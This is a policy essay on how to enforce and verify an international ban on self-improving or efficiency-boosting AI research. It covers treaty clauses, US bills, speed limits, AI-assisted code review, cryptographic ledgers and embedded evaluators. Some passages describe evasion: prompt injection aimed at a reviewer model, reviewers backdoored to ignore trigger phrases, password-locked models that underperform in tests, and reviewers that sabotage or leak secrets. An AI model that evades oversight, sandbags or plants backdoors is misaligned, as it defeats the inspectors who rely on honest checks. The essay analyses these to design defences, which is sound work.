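Article VIII also forbids states from assisting prohibited research, for example by funding, teaching, publishing or hosting it. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. All three states would be responsible. An inspector at the data centre might find only the job log, because the code review took place in one of the other two countries and the design document is in the remaining one.

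#### How states would enforce the ban

Under Article IX, each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and receive reports of prohibited discoveries made by accident. Any rule that prohibits changes based on their effects needs a reporting channel like this, because a researcher may not know that a change is prohibited until she sees the result.

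For checks between states, MIRI's report suggests interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The list is open-ended, but it does not include code or experiment logs, so an AI reviewer would be an addition to the draft. The website's *Article IX* adds monitoring of researchers' whereabouts and would have inspectors from a new international agency conduct the interviews. In the report's version, American and Chinese officials conduct them, and the researcher's own government may supervise to prevent misconduct, though few people would reveal a secret project in front of one of their own officials.

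These methods are practical partly because the field is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, which is a much larger group to interview.

### American bills

Members of Congress put forward several proposals on self-improving AI in 2026, and none appears to have become law by early December.

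Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest bill in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence as an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules for it.

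The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one of six listed characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to the libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

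These are properties of a finished model, so an inspector would have to test the model. Code and experiment records would help less, except by showing the results of the developer's own tests. A company might technically comply by dividing a research system among several models, none of which could automate research alone.

Reason also objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, because the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the earlier bill, so the term is still undefined.

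*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, then still a plan, based on a summary Khanna shared with CNBC. The act would ban models that recursively improve themselves or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. A change to shutdown controls should be visible in a code repository, so a reviewer could check that part fairly easily. The act would also put independent auditors inside every frontier lab and make it a crime for employees to disable logging, and a review that depends on logs would need some rule like this.

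On 7 December, a California state senator introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, sponsored by George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would set up monitoring of automated AI research but would not ban anything. A press release from Whitesides's office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, sets out its main provisions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would track how far AI systems can develop later models on their own. Federal evaluators could ask companies that have testing agreements with the government for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI systems complete without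 human review and the methods behind those estimates. A later ban on automated AI research would require the same figures, and the government would already have some years of data from before the ban, when companies had less reason to distort it.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act would demand much more material. Before deploying an advanced system, a developer would have to give federal evaluators its data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and architecture, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. Evaluators could learn a lot from this about the methods behind models a company wanted to deploy, but they would see little of its failed experiments or of methods it was saving for its next model.

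### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. The speed limit addresses the difficulty of defining recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei argues that people treat self-improvement as all or nothing when it is "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end, AI companies have for years used AI models to write code that filters data and to speed up calculations on their chips. At the other, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period during which a much more capable model may not help improve the next one. This would draw a line between the two extremes without requiring anyone to measure how automated the research is.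 The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

A reviewer could check much of this from ordinary records. The experiment tracker would show when training ended, and usage logs would show who used the new model afterwards and what they asked it to do. Someone would still have to judge whether the new model is significantly more capable than the last, and a company could argue that it isn't. They would also have to judge the purpose of the work, because the ban depends on it, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes that rule as covering "research aimed at improving future models". An engineer who used the new model to speed up the company's general software might help the next model too.

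Developers could also exploit the timing. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, but a nearly finished model may be almost as useful as the final one, so a company could use it for research in the last weeks of a long training run. The company could also have the new model write training material for an older model, then use the older one for research. A well-drafted law would start the period when the first usable version exists and cover models trained on the new model's output.

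Häggström thinks the wait is far too short and calculates that six 14-day waits would delay dangerous AI by 84 days if it is six generations away. With Amodei's 90 days, the delay would be about 18 months, if no other work speeds up to compensate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei had already said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

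### Defining a ban by its outcome, or by a list

American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell from its words what it forbids. A ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence would be open to this challenge. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can show which characteristics lead to one, and a researcher planning an experiment can't find out whether it would be a crime. The Sanders-Casar bill makes this worse by punishing reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A careful company might abandon harmless work, and a bold one could claim that it saw no connection with superintelligence. An AI reviewer could not apply the ban any better than a judge, since it would have to predict where a line of research was going.

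A list of named methods tells researchers in advance what is prohibited, but it goes out of date. In 2016 the most impressive AI system was arguably the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which, as the website's *Article VIII* notes in a footnote, does not fit neatly into the stages by which companies now build models. Experts listing dangerous methods that year would probably have described systems like AlphaGo, and they could not have included the transformer, which first appeared in 2017. Lists can work for a while when a field agrees on its most dangerous experiments. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA that contains toxin genes. But biologists could name the toxins, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns methods that nobody has invented.

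Somebody has to keep the list current, and under MIRI's draft the Research Controls division would do it. In the United States the job would usually go to a federal agency, but in 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress can still explicitly give an agency the power to define a term, so Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) goes too far when it concludes that Congress can no longer delegate definitions to agencies. But Congress would be unwise to leave "recursive self-improvement" undefined and hope that courts accept an agency's definition.

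American drug law combines the two approaches. It lists controlled substances, allows officials to add to the list, and since 1986 has also covered many unlisted chemicals that are "substantially similar" to the most strictly controlled ones. An AI agreement could apply a similar combination to MIRI's two classes. Named methods would be prohibited research, with criminal penalties. Any other work that seemed to make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train would be controlled research, which a developer must declare. This second definition is vague, but the vagueness would do less harm than in a criminal ban, because a developer who misread it would have to file a late declaration rather than face prison.

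Governments could also limit the results of research instead of the research itself, for example by setting a floor on perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. An inspector could recompute a model's perplexity on text the developer had never seen, without reading any research code. But the limit could miss gains in capability. The three Claude Sonnet models in the first section differed in capability even though they had the same pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated. Developers would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

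### One clause rewritten

The report's version of Article VIII restricts training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop general-purpose AI. An invented replacement shows what a checkable clause might look like:

> A declared developer may use more than 10^19 FLOP in a training run only if its training program is on the approved list or the run is part of a registered comparison. In a registered comparison, the developer trains one language model with the reference program of 1 January 2027 and another with the new program, on the same text, using between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP for each. If the new program reaches the reference model's final loss with less than 90% of the FLOP used to train the reference model, the developer must report the result within three days and may not use or share the program again. Otherwise the program goes on the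 approved list.

A reviewer could apply this clause almost mechanically. It would compare each training program with the list, look for the paired runs in the experiment tracker, divide one amount of computing power by the other, and check both against the job log. The new optimiser needed 80% as much training as the old one, so the researcher would have to report it and stop. Very small tests would remain unrestricted, since the limit of 10^19 FLOP is about seven hours' work for one H100. Because the reference program never changes, a developer couldn't get a threefold gain approved as a series of small ones, and the total gain on this measure could never exceed about 11%.

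But the rewritten clause no longer covers everything that worried MIRI. Loss measures only how well a model predicts text. A new form of reinforcement learning might make a model far better at planning research without improving its loss, and the clause would then put that method on the approved list. The clause would not cover better data, because both runs use the same text. A method that helps only in large runs would pass a test at 10^21 FLOP, and an approach to AI that does not predict text would have no loss to compare. University researchers would be exempt unless they were declared developers.

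The clause would also prohibit some work that MIRI wants to allow. A company that found a cheaper way to train a model for reading medical notes would have to abandon it, because the clause leaves out the exemption for specific applications. Restoring the exemption would again require reviewers to determine what the work was for.

The researcher could manipulate even the measured saving. Most optimisers work badly with the wrong step size, which controls how much the model changes after each batch. The researcher could choose a poor step size for the registered comparison, record a saving of only 8%, and correct it once the program was on the approved list.

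## Setting up the review: records, access and protection of secrets

Inspectors need a procedure for getting records to the reviewer and the verdict back to them, even when the reviewer can apply a clause almost mechanically. Scher outlines one in his proposal for AI-assisted code review. An AI system would screen all research and production code at a declared developer, and perhaps experiment logs and research documents as well. It would report only what bears on compliance, such as that a piece of code "implements a novel training algorithm". Programmers already use AI tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot to check code, though mainly for bugs and security holes.

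Scher says inspectors must be able to confirm that the right review happens every time it should. They also need a reviewer that has the relevant skills, can't be tricked into passing a violation, and doesn't sabotage the check. He doesn't offer a design that solves either problem, but other researchers have worked on parts of both.

### From declaration to finding

The developer begins by declaring its code repositories, experiment trackers and computing clusters, and who can use them. Inspectors then know where each kind of record should be. (The list may be incomplete, and reading the records on it won't reveal that.)

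Scher also proposes that developers register their research plans in advance. In the invented optimiser experiment, the researcher would submit her design document before booking any chips, and an AI system could screen it much faster than a hospital ethics board screens a medical study. The main benefit would be fewer accidental violations. Developers would also lose an excuse, because if prohibited research turned up later, either the authorities had misjudged a plan they had seen or the developer had evaded registration, which is itself a flagrant violation. But Scher notes that the effects of research are hard to predict, so the authorities might approve a plan whose results turn out to break the rule.

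#### Fixing the records

Next, the developer commits to a snapshot of its records using a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any length into a short string (64 characters for SHA-256, a common hash function). Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same string. The developer can give inspectors the hash of its whole repository today and keep the code private. If the inspectors ask for the code six months later, they can hash what they receive and check whether the hashes match.

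A rival could guess the contents of a short settings file by hashing each likely version until one matches, so the developer should add a long random string to each file before hashing it. Git, the standard software for code repositories, already labels every change with a hash. But many repositories use an older hash function, SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

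Scher suggests that developers keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code for later audit. In a typical design, the developer signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Each entry also contains the hash of the one before it, so if the developer rewrote an earlier entry, every later entry would no longer match the inspectors' copy.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a similar device, cryptographic escrow, as a way to start an agreement between states that distrust each other. A state commits to sensitive information now and reveals it after a delay, which the parties can shorten as the agreement matures. The paper warns that somebody must open some entries, preferably at random or on suspicion, because otherwise a state could commit to a lie that goes undetected for years.

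A hash shows that a file has not changed since the developer made the hash, but not that the file was genuine to begin with or that it describes the program that ran. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya proposes collecting evidence from the servers' network cables instead. Devices on the cables would hash all the traffic in and out of a group of AI servers and send the inspectors only the hashes. The developer would keep the traffic and write a manifest of what it contained. Inspectors could later pick any stretch of traffic and require the developer to produce the data inside a secure room. If the data were missing or did not match the hashes, the developer would fail the challenge. Cankaya points out that a software fault or a stray cosmic ray can also cause a mismatch, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand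 on how to tell a malfunction from cheating.

#### Linking the work to the rule

The AI reviewer now goes through the job log and finds the code version, settings, author and stated purpose of each job. For the optimiser experiment, it would find two jobs of 192 chip-hours each, open their entries in the experiment tracker, match the code to the snapshot, and learn from the design document that the researcher was testing a new optimiser. It could also check the compute reported in the tracker. Each job should come to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so an entry that reported a tenth of that would need explaining.

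The automated reviewer then applies the rule. Under the clause as rewritten in the previous section, it would flag the new training program if the researcher had not registered a comparison or had not reported the saving within three days.

Scher proposes a parallel check that starts from the cluster. Anyone who trained a model on monitored chips would submit all the code for every run, or for every run above some size. A reviewer would confirm that each method was already known or had no relevance to frontier AI. This would also cover customers who rent chips but are not declared developers. Reviewers could therefore examine the optimiser when the researcher proposes it, when she tests it, and when the company trains a large model with it.

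The review could even become a condition of using the chips. Harack and colleagues describe training hardware that stays locked until an authority has examined the training plan (the data, algorithms, settings and starting weights) and issued a licence. Under a similar rule for research code, the scheduling software would refuse any job whose code had no matching review certificate. On monitored chips, this would provide strong evidence that every review took place. It would also stop work at the company whenever the reviewer was slow or mistaken, and researchers who run dozens of small tests a day would be affected most.

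#### What people do with a flag

The reviewer sends a limited finding to human inspectors, who look into it. They would still be needed even if the reviewer were very good. Harack and colleagues give the example of training code that makes a model perform badly unless the user types a password, so that it looks harmless in tests while its owners can use its full abilities. They expect automated tools to catch such obvious tricks but are unsure whether the tools could verify algorithms alone. They also say that states may regard letting a human assessor read algorithm code as a serious security problem, so people should read it sparingly.

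One suggestion is to let each country's own regulator read the code. The regulator would publish its judgement in a registry, next to the owner's name and a hash of the code, and foreign inspectors would see only that entry. This protects secrets well, but it relies on a regulator that may want its national champion to pass. Harack and colleagues argue that a public endorsement would at least make a violation more damaging to the state if it came out.

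*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a working prototype in which an AI model checks private data under a plan that both sides have signed. A developer that receives a flag can appeal within a set time by submitting more evidence or proposing a better question, which the model considers inside the same sealed system. A public ledger records both failed and successful appeals, so it would show if a developer kept trying new wording until something passed. The argument for this process is that evidence must exist to disprove any wrong flag. That is reasonable for a fact, such as whether someone registered a comparison, but weaker for a rule about purpose, because an innocent researcher may have nothing on file that shows what she intended.

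### What a finding gives away

Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. Harack and colleagues think algorithm code may be the most sensitive thing a developer declares. If the reviewer explained its flag by writing that the new optimiser "uses only the sign of each update", a rival's engineers could probably rebuild the method from that phrase alone.

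A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. A choice from sixteen fixed reasons carries at most four bits, but a written report has no such limit.

| What leaves the building | What it can reveal about one job | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | That there is a problem, but not which rule or record it concerns |
| One of 16 fixed outcomes, such as "unlisted program, no registered comparison" | 4 bits | Which rule is at issue and which records to ask for |
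| Full report | Potentially the whole method | The reviewer's evidence and reasoning |

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for the narrowest option. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system for analysing radiation readings from nuclear warheads. The parties would jointly develop its software, which runs on simple hardware that both can inspect. Inspectors receive only a "go" or "no-go" result. Cankaya also discusses Agentic Witnessing, a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and answers only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error".

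Small outputs add up, however. Suppose the reviewer judges 1,000 jobs a day and flags ten. If its makers had rigged it to leak, its choice of which ten to flag could carry about 78 bits a day, or roughly ten characters of text. At that rate, forty lines of code would take more than five months to leak, but a forty-character hint would take four days. *Auditor in a box* suggests limiting some recurring checks to one bit a week, or 52 bits a year. The inspectors would then learn only that something was wrong with at least one of that week's 7,000 jobs. A refusal to answer can also carry information. Cankaya notes that a device can leak a bit by failing on purpose, and recommends that the two sides agree on how many failures they will tolerate.

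The number of bits is also a poor measure of their value. In a comment on *Auditor in a box*, a reader imagines a model with secret instructions to raise a false alarm if the company uses a particular training technique. The company would win its appeal, but its rival would have learned that it uses the technique. An honest check can also reveal secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors who write a test for a particular algorithm learn something from the result about how the developer trains its models, and could learn a lot from a set of such tests.

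In the scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues, the developer may read a test's code and refuse to run it. But a developer that has read the test can also write a program that passes it while defeating its purpose, so inspectors have reason to keep part of it hidden. Harack and colleagues expect each side to propose ways to check the code, and they do not know how this exchange would end. Strict coding conventions would help, because a reviewer could then check small, standard modules. Publishing older algorithms after a few years would also help, since competitors would have caught up by then and the ledger could show whether the published code is the original.

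For most flags, the best compromise seems to be for the reviewer to give inspectors a reason chosen from a fixed list. If inspectors received only a "no", they would have to either drop the matter or demand far more access, while a full report could reveal the developer's method over what may be a false alarm. The reviewer could still write the full report, as long as it stayed in the developer's building. The developer would need it to prepare an appeal, and if the appeal failed, a small panel could read it on site.

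### Who supplies the reviewer

The developer could supply the reviewing model. Its own AI systems would probably be best at analyzing its code, and no outside software would need access to its files. But the developer could train the model to ignore any file that contained a certain phrase, and inspectors would have trouble detecting this. The model might also have its own interest in the result if the agreement restricted work on its successors, which is one way the sabotage Scher worries about could arise.

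If the inspectors supplied the model and kept its weights secret, the developer could not practice evading it beforehand. The commenter on *Auditor in a box* prefers a closed model for this reason. But the developer would have to let a rival's software read its most valuable code, and could protect that code only by limiting what information came out of the review.

Both sides could instead agree on an open model, which *Auditor in a box* uses. Each can examine the model and run its own copy, but a dishonest developer can also use its copy to practise cheating. The obvious method is prompt injection, in which the developer hides text in a file, such as a comment addressed to the AI system, that leads the model to pass the code. A developer with a copy can try thousands of versions in private and submit the one that works, whereas one who has to guess will often fail at the first attempt.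 *Auditor in a box* suggests penalties for anyone caught doing this and a more sensitive classifier, with appeals to correct the extra false alarms.

The same commenter proposes a panel of five models from five auditing companies in five countries. A flag would leave the building only if three of the models agreed, so a government that wanted to use flags to leak secrets would have to corrupt at least three. This is probably the most promising arrangement, particularly if the developer has never had access to some of the models. It would not help much if all five models had learned from similar data and had the same blind spots.

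An agreement with many members would also have to settle which of them runs the panel. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, explains that such treaties often rely on an institution because states struggle to coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections and find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

### Confirming which model ran, and on what

Whoever supplies the model, each side will want to know that the agreed version read the real files under the agreed instructions, and that nobody altered the verdict. The two sides can state this requirement by recording hashes of the model's weights, its instructions and the code snapshot, and expecting the same hashes with the verdict. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a similar scheme for audits of AI models, in which a public registry holds a certificate for each audit. It warns that developers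 may change their models more often than auditors can examine them. An automated reviewer, however, could issue a new certificate for every change to the code.

The harder problem is trusting the computer that calculates the hashes. The *Auditor in a box* prototype uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the computer's owner can't look inside. When a program starts there, the chip hashes the program and signs the result with a key built into the hardware, so an outsider can confirm exactly which code is running.

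This may be good enough for two companies, but MIRI doubts that existing AI chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues go further, arguing that unrestricted physical access by a competent state undermines all protections in hardware. Spies could also tamper with a chip at the factory. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers hid a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. The change was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

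Other designs therefore depend on a building that both sides guard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. Inspectors could use them to confirm that the models, data and code a state has declared are genuine and have the required properties. Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a mutually verified data centre where a developer could show that a training plan follows the rules before receiving a licence.

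Cankaya's version is the most detailed, and it does without any chip that both sides trust. A sealed room inside the developer's data centre holds at least three sets of computers from different suppliers. The developer's side trusts one, the inspectors' side another, and a third party the last. To adapt the design to code review, the steps might be as follows:

1. The inspectors send in the hash of a ledger entry through a one-way optical link.
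2. The developer supplies the files, and glass splitters send identical copies to all the computers.
3. Each computer hashes the files, checks them against the ledger, and runs the reviewer.
4. The computers compare their verdicts, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree.
5. Both sides receive the same message and can see that it contains nothing else.

The room holding the review computers could be as small as three server racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than a whole data centre. If the computers produce different results, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. This rule works for arithmetic, but language models often give different verdicts on ambiguous code. The computers would probably have to run the same reviewer, or the same panel of reviewers, with identical settings and rounding. Different results would then point to a fault or tampering rather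 than to ambiguity in the code.

Cankaya would audit a random sample, which works well when violations are common. If 1% of records break the rules, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But if a single experiment among 10,000 is prohibited, 300 checks have a 3% chance of including it. Enforcing a ban on research therefore requires a reviewer that reads every record. That may be practical, because reading the code for a training run takes far less computing power than repeating the run.

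None of these facilities is ready. Baker and colleagues think developers could probably get around the technical measures until researchers make substantial progress on a list of unsolved problems. Their study also concerns rules for thousands of chips running for months, whereas the optimiser test used eight chips for two days. A method that accounts for most of a data centre's work could easily miss an experiment that small.

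### Outside evaluators in AI companies

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. In autumn 2026, Anthropic began giving outsiders this kind of access, though to assess risk rather than enforce a ban.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had begun getting access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), a report for the French technology site Clubic, notes that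 Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic also lists SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators. It is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

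METR's arrangement differs from an inspection most in the right to redact. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Those details would also show whether a company had broken a limit on research. A treaty would have to specify which facts a developer may never withhold, such as the existence of an unlisted training program.

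METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. It covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR states in the report that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers cannot see the redacted information, but they know whether the people who saw it thought it mattered. An AI reviewer could include a similar statement with its findings.

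Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access or money is in a weaker position than an inspector with a legal right to enter.

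#### Would read-only access be enough?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspection needs no new technology. Under its proposal, the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's AI companies with read-only access to code repositories, work logs, internal messages and data on computing use. Companies already keep these records, so giving inspectors access would "likely be as simple as" granting permissions. Inspectors could question employees and have AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, search the files for possible violations.

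METR's arrangement supports part of this argument. Anthropic announced it about a month after committing to stronger outside assessment, and it didn't require a new chip. A government that wanted to check its own companies could probably move nearly as fast. Human inspectors can also ask a researcher why she ran a test, and her reason may not be recorded in any repository.

Read-only access stops inspectors from changing the files, but the company still can. Without a ledger of hashes, employees could secretly edit a design document the night before an inspection. AI agents would make the search faster, but an inspector who used the company's own agents would have to trust software from the company being inspected. *AI Frontiers* also suggests looking first at the jobs that use the most computing power. That would suit a limit on large projects, but it would put the optimiser test near the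 bottom of the list.

The greater doubt is whether secrets would be safe. AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would see a great deal, but replies that states can already steal AI companies' secrets through spies, hackers and bribed employees. This reply has some merit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) similarly suggests that ordinary auditors may be less of a risk than employees, because AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers. It recommends that auditors who need full access work in secure rooms on the company's premises.

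An official from a rival state with legal access to every repository, and an AI agent to read them, could learn far more in a week than a departing employee, who takes mostly what she remembers, or a spy, who has to avoid getting caught. By contrast, METR's staff work for a nonprofit in the same country as the company they review, and that company invited them and can redact what they publish. Wide access could also undermine the agreement itself, because each government's inspectors would learn the other side's best training methods, and either government could use those methods in secret if the agreement collapsed.

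## Telling prohibited work from permitted work when the code serves both

An inspector could have complete and accurate records and still not know whether a project was permitted, because much of the code used in AI research is general-purpose. An optimiser, for example, does the same calculation whether the model predicts English words or the shapes of proteins. Programmers write code this way so that other teams can reuse it.

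The reviewer can often learn more from how the code is used than from the code itself. Someone who wants a better protein model usually stops when the model works. Someone who trains models of five sizes, each several times larger than the last, and fits a curve to the results is probably trying to predict how the method would perform in a much larger run. The metric the researcher tries to improve is also a clue, since a protein project has little need for tests of general reasoning. Both clues are harder to fake than the purpose stated in a design document.

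Later use is also hard to disguise. If the language-model team imports the protein team's optimiser, the repository records the import, though by then people already know about the method. Scher also suggests testing finished models for unexplained gains in capability. Such a gain might show that a permitted project had contributed to a prohibited one, but he thinks test results could justify only further investigation.

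### Five cases

The reviewer applies three rules to each of the five invented projects below. The effect rule prohibits any change that cuts the computing power needed to train a general-purpose model by more than 10%. The method list prohibits both training across distant sites and models that reason in hidden activations. The allowlist rule requires permission for any run above 10^19 FLOP that uses an unlisted training program.

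| Project | Effect rule | Method list | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper optimiser, tested on a protein model | Undecided | Permitted | Needs permission |
| Safety-testing environment | Undecided | Permitted | Permitted |
| Interpretability result that speeds up models | Undecided until someone trains with it | Permitted | Permitted until someone trains with it |
| Faster software for serving an existing model | Depends on the unit | Permitted | Permitted |
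| Training across a group of hospitals | Permitted | Prohibited | Needs permission |

In the optimiser case, the reviewer sees two runs on protein data, a 20% saving, and a design document about drug discovery. To apply the effect rule, it would need the same comparison on a language model. Nobody has run that comparison, and the agreement is meant to prevent exactly that experiment. Inspectors could run it in a sealed room and reveal only whether the saving passed 10%. Two runs of 10^20 FLOP would take eight H100s about 17 hours.

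Optimisers may be easier to judge from small tests than other inventions are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam, a widely used optimiser, with SGD, an older one, and found that Adam's advantage stayed about the same as models grew. But the comparison covered only one pair of optimisers on small language models, and it doesn't show whether a saving found on protein data would carry over to text.

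A safety team might build a simulated office network where an AI agent gets a long task and a chance to cheat. A program scores whether the agent finished and whether it cheated. Another team could use the same score as the reward in reinforcement learning without changing the environment's code. Scher includes good practice environments of this kind among the things states would have to stop from spreading.

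The reviewer can tell testing from training because testing leaves the model's weights, and therefore their hash, unchanged. It can't settle whether to allow the safety team to train a model to stop cheating, since that training will probably also make the model better at long office tasks. The allowlist doesn't help, because it covers training programs rather than the tasks they use. An agreement could allow the training on condition that nobody builds on the resulting model. The reviewer could check whether any later run started from that model, but a developer could still train another model on its output.

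Interpretability researchers study what a model's internal numbers represent. Suppose one of them, while looking for signs of deception, finds that a third of a model's attention calculations, which relate each word to earlier ones, have no effect on its answers. A colleague could use this one-sentence finding to design a model that needs less computation. The records contain analysis scripts and a test in which she switched those calculations off, but no training run that would show a reduction in computation. The reviewer could flag the first training run that used the new design. Whether the agreement prohibits the finding itself depends on how it treats accidental discoveries.

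Developers constantly look for ways to speed up serving software, which runs finished models for their customers. MIRI's draft aims to keep existing AI in use, so this work looks permitted, although the broader version of the draft's article on research also covers efficiency of use. The result of applying the effect rule depends on the unit of measurement. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, a method that saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Its effect would be zero under a limit set in FLOP but might be large under one set in chip-hours.

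Faster serving software can also speed up training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many practice answers, and developers often use their serving software to produce them. If writing answers takes 70% of the chip time and new software doubles the speed of that step, the whole run takes 65% as long. The reviewer can check whether a training program imports the serving code, but at a company with one shared library, every training program will. The agreement could require separate copies for serving and training, which would mean some extra work for the engineers.

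Privacy law may prevent hospitals from pooling patient records, so each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and exchanges updates with the others over ordinary internet links. A secret project could use the same technique to spread a large training run across many small sites. The method list prohibits the technique, which the reviewer could easily recognise, but the ban would stop a useful medical project. MIRI's narrower version of the ban depends on whether the work would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored sites, which the reviewer can't tell from a small medical run.

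The reviewer could, however, check whether the engineering fits the stated need. A medical model with 100 million weights, at two bytes each, takes 16 seconds to send over a link of 100 megabits a second. A model a thousand times larger takes about four and a half hours. Hospitals that exchange updates to the smaller model once an hour hardly need to compress them. If their engineers spent months shrinking updates a thousandfold, the reviewer would have good reason to question the work. An allowlist could approve the hospitals' program for named sites and models below a fixed size.

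In most of these cases, the reviewer can establish where the code was used but not what it could do elsewhere. It may need a third verdict besides "permitted" and "prohibited", which would approve the work for its stated use but require monitoring of the files. If someone later imported them into a general-purpose training program, the import would be flagged. Someone could evade the monitoring by retyping forty lines from memory, so the reviewer would have to compare what programs do as well as their text.

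### Small tests and large effects

The effect rule assumes that an innovation saves about as much in a small test as in a real run. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is false for some of the most important innovations. Ho and others had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a small model one at a time, they found that most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10, and adding estimates from other studies still left the total below 100.

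They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a series of sizes, all under 30 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the tiny models they trained and is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve.

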